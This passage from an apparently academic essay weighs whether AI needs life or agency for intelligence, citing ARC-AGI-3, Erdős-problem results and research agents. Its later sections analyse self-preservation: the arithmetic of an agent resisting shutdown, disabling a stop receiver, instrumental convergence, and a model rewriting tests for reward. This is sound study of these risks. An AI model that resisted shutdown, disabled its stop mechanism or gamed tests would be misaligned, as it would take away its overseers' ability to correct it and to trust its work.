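That premise fits the planning programs Roli and colleagues discuss, because programmers describe every object in them by hand. It fits a language model much less well, because the model learns facts about weight, corners and coconuts from text, and nobody gives it a list of uses for engine blocks. Roli and colleagues reply that a learning system's categories are still "implicitly" given by its design and training. But inherited senses and past learning shape a person's categories too. To exclude the machine, they need to explain which uses it could not work out from its training.

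Their explanation is that algorithms do not want anything, so nothing is relevant to them. But the robot in their example already has the goal of opening coconuts, and it might pursue that goal well without caring about it, as a chess program does.

Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on *Thoughts on paper "How Organisms Come to Know the World"* objects that a language model has plenty of such history, in the weights it learned and in the text of the conversation so far. This is a good reply if "history" means memory. Roli and colleagues mean a history in which the system's earlier activity built its present body. A language model has no history of that kind, but they would still have to show that finding new uses requires one.

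### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that puts AI systems in a position rather like the robot's. The test is a collection of small video games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to experiment, notice what matters, guess the goal and make a plan. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people had finished. They also ran players that moved at random for up to a million steps, to check that luck alone would not get anyone past the later levels.

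The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a good human player took. The designers square the ratio of the two to penalise trial and error. If the human player needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent on the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent.

In March 2026 the best system on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At the time, these results looked like excellent evidence for Jaeger's view. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels.

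Astra's two scores differ because of the surrounding software, called a harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this second harness, even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC Prize prefers a simple harness because it makes models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. A fair comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore uses their scores with the standard harness, which were 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

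A harness can also contain human insight. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses after studying three of the games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game but stayed at 0 on a different one. That harness contained a strategy, devised by people, that happened to suit some games. A harness that keeps a model's own reasoning supplies memory, which seems fair, since people bring their memories to the games too.

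Defenders of the life-based view can correctly reply that people defined these problems beforehand. The designers wrote the rules and winning condition of every game, and nothing in a game changes until the player acts. But the problems were well defined only for the designers. Jaeger wrote that nothing in an algorithm's small world ever remains hidden from it, yet Astra had to discover the rules by playing, as people did. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand it had devised. Jaeger lists finding new ways to represent what one knows among the things that algorithms cannot do.

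It is unclear how new the games were to Astra. The foundation suspects that developers' models had been exposed to a lot of material from its two earlier tests, and OpenAI might have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation tried to guard against this by making the private games, on which it scores models, very different from the public ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that machines can only handle situations whose rules someone has explained to them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine could recognise a problem where nobody had put one.

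### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. AI companies often test their models on them, but their announcements can be misleading. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, when it had only found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom was much more impressed in August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten new results by its Astra model. However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many.

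A test with a fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and stated each one in Lean. Epoch AI presented the test on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the statement without help. Astra, one of the first five systems tested, solved two problems (3 per cent). By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 as solved, including solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

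The 3 per cent figure is not evidence that machines are limited by not being alive, because no human mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems when Bloom chose them.

These problems are extremely well defined. People posed them, translated them into Lean and judged them worth solving, and a computer can check the answers. Jaeger expected algorithms to do well at long proofs, so these results do not refute him. People still have to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original question.

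The earlier paper, by Roli and colleagues, is more open to challenge because it used mathematics as an example of what algorithms cannot do. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. They wrote that each move to the next room is an insight, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic". But by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Quanta Magazine describes one solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

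Applying an old tool to a problem that it had never solved is very close to finding a new affordance. Roli and colleagues could object that the machine merely deduced the answer. But by that standard no mathematician's proof would count as a discovery, including Wiles's, because a correct proof always follows from its premises.

### Open-ended research

Research often starts without a clear idea of what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so an agent could not look up the answer. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may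 no longer be reliable.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful processors and the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours, gave up on all of them and wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind would work.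 One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Automated reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents gave all the faults similar weight and responded by adding caveats. This is the best evidence in these studies for Jaeger's view, since he predicts that an algorithm won't be able to tell what matters.

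People had defined less of the problem here than in the games or the mathematics. They supplied the question, deadline and format, but the agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question and when to start over. So the machines did worst on the least well-defined task, as Jaeger would expect.

It is less clear that the agents failed because they are not alive. Most living people could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, and the original authors took months. The agents also lost track of their instructions over time, which suggests memory was part of the problem, as it was for Astra with the standard harness. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main fault was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on an early idea.

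The researchers acknowledge other limits. They studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although this agent found and used real data where the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. More reasoning had also improved the papers compared with the pilot runs. The team called its summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and the "yet" separates its conclusion from Jaeger's. The best ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness rose to more than 60 per cent within six months of a result that looked hopeless, so one failure is weak evidence that machines will never succeed.

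### Whether the claim is still testable

When a machine succeeds, the defenders usually reply that people had already defined the problem. This is sometimes a good reply. Roli and colleagues discuss Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve and learn to exploit "new" sources of food. The organisms could use these sources only because the programmers, who had created everything in that world, had made them edible when they set up the simulation.

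The reply is much weaker for a machine that deals with things its makers did not create, such as the hardness of an engine block. Roli and colleagues reasonably say that if someone had programmed the robot to find the coconut trick, it would not count as a discovery. But they also exclude anything implicit in the robot's program or training. If a critic can decide what was implicit after seeing the machine succeed, no success could count against the claim.

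The claim would be testable if its defenders said in advance what result would refute it. For example, a robot could face a series of household emergencies in a workshop full of ordinary objects. Its makers would first hand over a record of its training, and people who had never met them would then invent the emergencies. These people would have to leave out the coconut example, since any recent language model may have been trained on text about it. If the robot regularly found uses for the objects that were not in the record, and did so about as often as capable people in the same workshop, it would have done what Roli and colleagues say is impossible.

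A test of relevance could go further than Kirgis and colleagues did by not giving the agent a research question. The agent would receive a field and a budget, and would have to decide what was worth studying. Experts would compare its choices and results with those of human researchers, without knowing which were which, and the organisers would publish every attempt. If the experts repeatedly ranked the agent's projects among the best, Jaeger's prediction would have failed. He could still object that people had chosen the field, but research councils also choose fields for human scientists.

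His life-based view would also gain support if machines with much better memory and training kept failing this test for many years while continuing to improve at well-defined problems. It would explain that pattern better than most of its rivals.

Organisms do cope with situations that nobody prepared them for. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes tadpoles that grew up with eyes on their tails and could still learn from what they saw, although the eyes had no direct connection to the brain. When barium destroys the heads of certain flatworms, they change the activity of only a few genes and grow new heads that tolerate it. Pezzulo and Levin contrast this with inventing new dishes by recombining old ones, which adds possibilities only within a fixed kind of problem. They agree with Jaeger that present machines lack much of this ability, but they treat the gap as a fault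 in how engineers build machines and propose design principles to close it. Their position explains the failed research papers about as well as Jaeger's does, and it fits better with how fast machines have improved.

### Success without understanding

Jaeger claims both that machines cannot do certain things and that what they do is only mimicry. A machine's performance can refute only the first claim.

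Roli and colleagues use an exhibit at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, to warn against judging by appearances. A dot of red light on the wall slips away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. It seems to be escaping on purpose, but a simple feedback mechanism moves it. The warning is fair, but a visitor could expose the dot by testing it further, since it can do nothing except avoid hands. A machine that passed every further test would be different, because nobody could point to anything it had failed to do.

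Roli and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their argument, that nobody may be able to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation by observation. They admit that the argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which an account based only on inputs and outputs leaves out. Biologists therefore have a good reason to use their account, but it gives no reason to expect that the imitation will fail at any particular task.

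A defender can therefore argue that the shorthand Astra invented for its games meant nothing to Astra, which may well be true and is compatible with a score of 99.9 per cent.

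## Whether powerful intelligence can be built without agency

Machines that act have produced many of the most impressive recent results. Astra had to press keys to find out the rules of its games, and the agents that tried open-ended research ran hundreds of experiments. Several researchers have nonetheless proposed building powerful AI that only answers, predicts or explains, mainly for safety. Their proposals also bear on whether intelligence needs even functional agency, which is much less than the agency Jaeger thinks it needs.

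### Tools that recommend

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to design an AI agent with goals that would be good for people. His review, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), objected that the institute had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the software has no goal that tricking her would serve.

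Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool displays that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Since the calculation is the same, he thought programmers could almost always replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. He expected general AI to work this way by default.

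Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to pick a good answer out of countless bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague. He replied that ordinary software also picks good answers over bad ones, and we don't need to assume that a route planner cares where the driver ends up. His reply shows that a powerful search does not require a goal in the world, but route planning may not tell us much about a machine that can plan anything.

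A tool's safety also depends on the person reading its report. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* imagined a tool that works out how to bring peace on Earth and displays the message "press Enter for achieving peace". The user presses Enter, and two years later no humans are left. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to list the likely effects of its plan, so a careful user might notice this one. But the list for a plan with a million steps would be very long, and a summary might leave out the harmful effect.

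### Bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler thought that people imagine advanced AI as a single mind with goals because they model it on human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed looking instead at the tasks AI systems perform for people, which he called services. Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* that each service delivers bounded results, with bounded resources, in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A translation system might draw on broad knowledge of the world and translate better than any human, but its task would still end when it returned the translated page.

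No single service in Drexler's framework has general intelligence. The generality comes from having a service for nearly everything, including one that develops new services. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler notes that AI research is itself a collection of tasks that people can automate, so AI technology could improve faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. He does not expect agents to disappear, but he regards them as one kind of product, like driverless cars, and denies that progress depends on them.

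Drexler also responds to the worry that a brilliant adviser would manipulate its clients. If a firm trains an investment adviser to maximise what its clients earn, the adviser could improve its results by frightening them into following its advice. The firm can remove this incentive by scoring each recommendation on what a client would earn by following it, whether or not she does. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages people find appealing.

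Drexler's proposal is weakest where the services are joined. A language model answering one request is about as bounded as a service can be, but the same model as part of an agent can answer thousands of requests in a row and pursue a goal for days. Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent. That is plausible if people choose the tasks and review the results in between, but if a program makes all those choices in pursuit of one goal, the bounds on each request hardly matter.

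### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a non-agentic design in much more detail. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent and have many goals but has almost no possible actions. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very few possible actions and no preferences about the world.

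It has two parts. The world model generates theories that might explain a body of data and gives each one a weight:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T) \times 2^{-L(T)}$$

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and L is the theory's length in bits. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data more likely, and each extra bit of length halves its weight, as it does for environments in Legg and Hutter's formula.

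The other part, the inference machine, answers questions. To find the probability that Y is the answer to a question X, it averages over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories explain the trials of a new drug equally well, but one gives a 1 per cent chance that the drug will damage a patient's liver and the other gives 41 per cent. The inference machine should average the two and answer 21 per cent. A neural network trained in the ordinary way might settle on one theory and confidently answer 1 per cent. The machine's answers should be calibrated, meaning that about 21 per cent of the claims it rates as 21 per cent likely should turn out to be true.

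The world model also has to separate what people write from what is true. If an advertisement claims that a cream cures eczema, the observed fact is that somebody wrote this. They may have written it because the cream works or because they sell it. A system that only imitates text would learn to repeat the claim.

Neither the world model nor the inference machine would learn from what happens after it gives an answer. Engineers would train the world model to explain a fixed collection of data, and the inference machine to match the probabilities that follow from the world model's theories. A properly posed question has only one correct probability, which leaves no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. The system would also start afresh with every question, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

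Predictions can still affect the world by being believed. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there, which keeps the bank open. Either prediction would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues would have people ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the answer. The system then no longer has two correct answers to choose between, but its answer is less useful to a customer who does see it.

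A Scientist AI could also help people choose experiments. An experiment can help decide between theories only if they predict different results. The system could calculate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty on average, and recommend the most informative ones. People would decide which to run, and the results would go into the next round of data.

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried the methods only on narrow subjects with short theories, and that nobody has shown how to scale them up. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, so the guarantee of a single right answer holds only for the ideal system. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without, and that ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable, but this is reassuring only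 if the extra bits don't help explain the data.

They also admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, doing it and reporting what happened. Their remedy is to have another copy of the system estimate the chance that an answer will cause harm, and to withhold the answer if that chance is too high. If a few lines of software can turn an excellent predictor into an agent, then the predictor already had much of what makes an agent capable, without having any goals.

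### The case for letting machines act

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. One is commercial. A driver wants to reach her destination more than she wants good directions. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows a machine down. If human approval takes up half the time that a trading system needs for a decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the system's speed. The human may not improve the decisions either. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, human judgement was an advantage at first. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

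The other reason is that a system can learn more from the same effort if it can choose what to look at, how long to think, which examples to study, what to look up and what to test. For instance, AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only when self-play took it to positions that had never come up in those games. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do everything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer.

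This proof implies only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, which would be true even if they were equally good. It also assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless.

Gwern's list also uses "action" for very different things. When a network focuses on one corner of a photograph, it selects among options, but this changes nothing outside the computer and shows no preference about the world. A Scientist AI could do this as much as any agent. Bengio and colleagues cite AlphaGo in support of their own position. The program had the rules of Go, which fit on about a page of code, and could generate as many practice games as it needed. A Scientist AI could similarly practise on examples generated by its own theories. But Go is an easier case because its rules are complete and known in advance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that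 the approach has been less successful when a system first has to learn how its world works.

Gwern's argument therefore has most force when the missing knowledge is not in the data and no amount of calculation will produce it.

### An example with a furnace

Suppose an engineer wants to find the melting point of a new alloy to within one degree. She knows it lies in a range of 1,024 degrees. Each test heats a fresh sample to one temperature and shows whether it melts.

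An answering system that may not run experiments has to rely on tests that other people happened to do. If they chose n temperatures at random, the gap between the nearest result below the melting point and the nearest one above it will average roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 1024}{n} \text{ degrees}$$

It would need about 2,000 results to reduce this gap to one degree. A system that may choose its own tests starts in the middle of the range. If the sample melts, it tries the middle of the lower half, and if not, the middle of the upper half. After n tests the remaining range is

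$$\frac{1024}{2^n} \text{ degrees}$$

so ten tests are enough. Gwern cites the general version of this result, which is that in some simple problems a learner that chooses its examples needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

Better reasoning could make up part of the difference. A system that understood metals well might predict the melting point from the alloy's composition without any tests. But if its theories could only place the melting point within a 40-degree range, and nobody had tested the alloy within that range, further thought would not narrow the range.

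In a third arrangement, the system recommends each test and the engineer approves and runs it. This also needs only ten tests, but it takes longer. If each test takes an hour and each approval takes another hour, the work takes 20 hours instead of 10. If a robotic laboratory then cuts each test to a minute, the work takes 10 hours and 10 minutes with approvals, and 10 minutes without them. So the system keeps most of the intellectual advantage that Gwern describes when a person carries out the actions, but the delay takes up a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

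Karnofsky anticipated the point about data. His tool could report what further information would be useful and why, and people could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. This is sensible, although every review they drop makes the tool a little more like an agent.

### What language models show

Language models are the best available test of these proposals, because the same network can be a predictor or part of an agent. Suppose that "rain" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time in a model's training text, and "snow" follows it 30 per cent of the time. In the first stage of training, developers penalise the model by the surprisal of the word that comes next. If the model gives "rain" a probability of 70 per cent, its average penalty is 0.88 bits. If it gives "rain" 90 per cent, the average penalty rises to 1.10 bits. The model therefore does best by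 matching the true frequencies. The penalty does not depend on what people do after reading the forecast, so this training does not reward the model for making rain more likely.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues do not regard a model at this stage as goal-directed, unlike a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. Yet the model can already translate, summarise and answer questions on a wide range of subjects. This is good evidence that a system can have broad ability without preferring some outcomes to others. A critic could say that the model borrowed the results of human agency, since the people who wrote its training text had goals. But people also learn most of what they know from others, and this does not make their knowledge less useful.

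However, predicting people means predicting agents. To continue a con man's letter, a model has to work out what he would write to get the money. A novelist can do the same without wanting any money, and her character can't take money from anyone. But if a program sends the model's letter to a real person and pastes the reply into the next request, that person may send real money. Bengio and colleagues agree that even a model with no further training can serve a goal in this way when the surrounding software supplies one. A predictor without goals can therefore be part of a system that has them.

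Reinforcement learning changes the network as well. Suppose programmers fix a certain kind of bug hastily nine times out of ten and carefully once. A model trained only to predict their code would reproduce these proportions. If developers then reward the model whenever the repaired program passes its tests, and careful repairs pass more often, the model will learn to favour careful repairs. It might also learn to rewrite the tests, if that earned the reward. In both cases, training has made what the model writes depend on the effects of its writing. Drexler argues that systems trained like this do not seek reward as such, since the reward is only what developers use to adjust them. He may be right, but a system that reliably brings about a result has functional agency whether or not it seeks the reward.

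Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models still want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. If no one asks them a question, he writes, "they’ll just sit there impassively until the end of time". Drexler (2025) suggests in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that people find this hard to accept because every intelligence they had known came from evolution. These are fair points against autonomous agency, but they have little bearing on functional agency during a task, which does not depend on who set the task.

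### Attempts to measure goals

Researchers have tried to replace such arguments with tests. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese. If the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse learns to go right, and if experimenters start putting it on the left, the mouse switches. A ball that rolls to the right because the floor slopes will keep doing so wherever the cheese is.

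This definition fits the difference between the two kinds of training. Suppose rude emails began to get better replies than polite ones. A model trained only on old emails would stay polite, but one trained on the replies it received would become ruder. The definition also shows why it can be hard to say whether a model is an agent. After training, the network may adapt only to changes it can detect in the text it is given, so much of the agency may lie in the training process or the surrounding software.

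In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities towards a goal someone gives them. They set models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks, such as building with blocks, that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They tested each model's component skills separately, worked out how well it could do if it applied those skills fully, and compared that with how well it did.

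The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that stacking blocks at random produces a tower 20 centimetres high, that a model's skills would allow it to reach 60, and that it actually reaches 50. Its goal-directedness is then

$$\frac{50-20}{60-20} = 0.75$$

The score reflects how fully a model uses the skills it has, so a weak model could score 1, while a highly capable one could score much less if it failed to measure the blocks properly. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, differed from task performance, and changed only moderately with instructions to try harder.

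So in these models, ability and goal-directedness were at least partly separate. The tasks were artificial, though, and the models are now well over a year old. The study also doesn't show whether a model has goals that nobody gave it. Developers who want a capable system with little drive can use the study's method to check whether they have built one.

### Agents in practice

By late 2026 the leading AI companies had largely chosen to build agents. They sell systems that write and test software, search the web and operate other programs, and they train their models specifically for such work. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's expectation as a testable prediction, and it turned out to be about half right. General-purpose language models did reach the public as tools that answered questions. Developers then turned them into agents, much as Karnofsky's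 critics had expected, and Gwern's commercial argument explains why.

Nobody has publicly shown a Scientist AI, or any other system designed to have no goals, matching these agents across research and software work. In narrower fields, systems that do not act have done extremely well, and Bengio and colleagues give AlphaFold as the best-known example. The market success of agents is weak evidence that powerful intelligence requires agency, because companies have spent enormous sums on agents and have never invested comparably in non-agentic designs.

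A fairer comparison would give one model the same hard problems and the same amount of computing under three sets of rules. Under the first, the model could run its own searches and experiments. Under the second, a person would have to approve and carry out each one. Under the third, the model would have only the data it started with. If the model did nearly as well under the second set of rules as under the first, given enough time, then doing without agency would mainly slow it down. If it did much worse, Gwern would be right that something about intelligence itself depends on acting.

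Until somebody runs a test like this, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that intelligence can be separated from agency in principle, because pure predictors already have broad abilities without any preference about outcomes. The separation is a disadvantage, though, when knowledge has to come from new experiments or decisions have to be quick. Nobody has shown that the hardest intellectual problems require an agent. For some practical tasks, such as steering a car around a child who runs into the road, a system that only recommends actions would be useless, but that is because nobody would have time to follow the recommendation.

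Science would still require agency even with a perfect Scientist AI. Someone would have to decide which questions matter, run the experiments and act on the results. The proposal leaves these tasks to people.

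## Whether a machine that is not alive can come to protect itself

A Scientist AI would have no reason to stay switched on, because it would not prefer any outcome to any other. But an agent with a task may have a reason to prevent shutdown, since it cannot finish the task if someone switches it off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasoned that a chess robot plays no more chess once it is off, so by its own standards almost anything that keeps it running is better than letting people unplug it. He expected the robot to also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called such tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted".

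Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises the argument. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged, improves its abilities and technology, and gains resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue these things. The AI researcher Stuart Russell summarised the point about survival as "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead", a line Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress.

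### The arithmetic of being stopped

Suppose that a robot has to fetch a cup of coffee, and that success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot could rule this out, but only by spending time and effort worth 0.05. Its expected results are

$$\text{allow shutdown: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.80$$

$$\text{prevent shutdown: } 1 - 0.05 = 0.95$$

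A robot that chooses the option with the higher expected value will prevent the shutdown. The same reasoning applies to a machine that plays chess or forecasts the weather, and it does not depend on the machine being alive. But if the chance of being stopped were only 3 per cent, allowing shutdown would be worth 0.97, and the robot would do better to make the coffee without trying to prevent shutdown.

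The argument needs four premises:

- **Planning.** The machine compares the likely results of different actions and chooses between them.
- **A representation of its own shutdown.** Its picture of the world includes the fact that someone could switch it off, and what would follow.
- **An unconditional goal.** Success counts for just as much after someone has told the machine to stop.
- **No overriding constraint.** Nothing else in the machine, such as a rule or a concern for people, outweighs what it would gain by resisting.

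Boudry points out that no chess engine resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. This is true, but an ordinary chess engine represents only the board, so it does not meet the second premise. Omohundro was talking about much more capable machines, which could also model their surroundings. A language model that works through a company's email can easily come across a message saying that the company plans to replace it.

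### Changing the goal

Now suppose that the robot's goal is to fetch the coffee unless someone tells it to stop, and that stopping when told counts as complete success. Allowing shutdown is then worth

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$$

while preventing it is still worth 0.95. The incentive to resist has gone, and the robot would be wasting its effort. Boudry thinks engineers should always set goals like this, to apply only while a system is running and subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a clause that reduces the system's reward to zero if it ever resists.

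The right values are hard to set. If the robot counted an ordered stop as worth only 0.5, allowing shutdown would be worth 0.90 and it would resist again. If it counted a stop as worth 1.5, it would do best to get itself stopped, perhaps by misbehaving until someone shut it down. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause their off button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

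Setting the two values exactly equal creates another problem, because the robot then has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose that its receiver for stop commands drains the battery, and that turning the receiver off would add 0.01 to the robot's score. The robot would score 1.01 with the receiver off and 1 with it on, so it would turn the receiver off even though it is indifferent to being stopped. For this reason among others, Nate Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an agent should tolerate shutdown and also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it.

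One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, while still doing as well as they can in whatever time they have. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid games. The agents learned this almost perfectly, but Thorstad objects that they give up reward as a result. In a game where an agent can collect one coin, or press a button that lengthens the game and collect two, an ordinary agent learns to press the button. Cullen's agents choose between the two lengths at random, so they average 1.5 coins, and they would still do so at random if the longer game offered a thousand. That loss may be acceptable for a coffee robot, but it would be large for an agent that is supposed to spend months on a research project. Whether to accept it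 depends on how likely machines are to resist being shut down without such training.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will probably do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

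This is a good objection to the idea that every intelligent machine would try to acquire everything it could. It is a weaker objection to the idea that such a machine would protect itself, because self-protection may take little time and effort. If Sia could prevent a likely shutdown in one second, doing so would shorten the customer's expected wait for the milk.

Gallow also finds that if Sia's desires were a random sample of all possible desires, she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or lead to more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, ten of which begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to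 adopt any plan, she will probably play.

Gallow treats an AI's desires as a random sample only for the sake of argument, and he notes that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. This helps his case against the more exotic goals. But companies train agents to complete long tasks, which a shutdown is most likely to interrupt, so real training may favour self-protection more than a random draw would.

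Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Bostrom's argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only if machines would pursue power almost regardless of the harm to everyone else. Thorstad thinks that current language models give some reason to doubt this. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad way of reaching a goal, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

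Alexander Turner and colleagues give a mathematical version of the convergence argument that counts possible goals. Suppose a machine will end up permanently in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If nothing is known about its goals, there is only a one in ten chance that it likes being switched off best. Thorstad replies by replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the machine can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, the same counting gives a chance of 90 in 99 that the machine's favourite state is there. Either people can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible machine would see that all these states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what machines will want.

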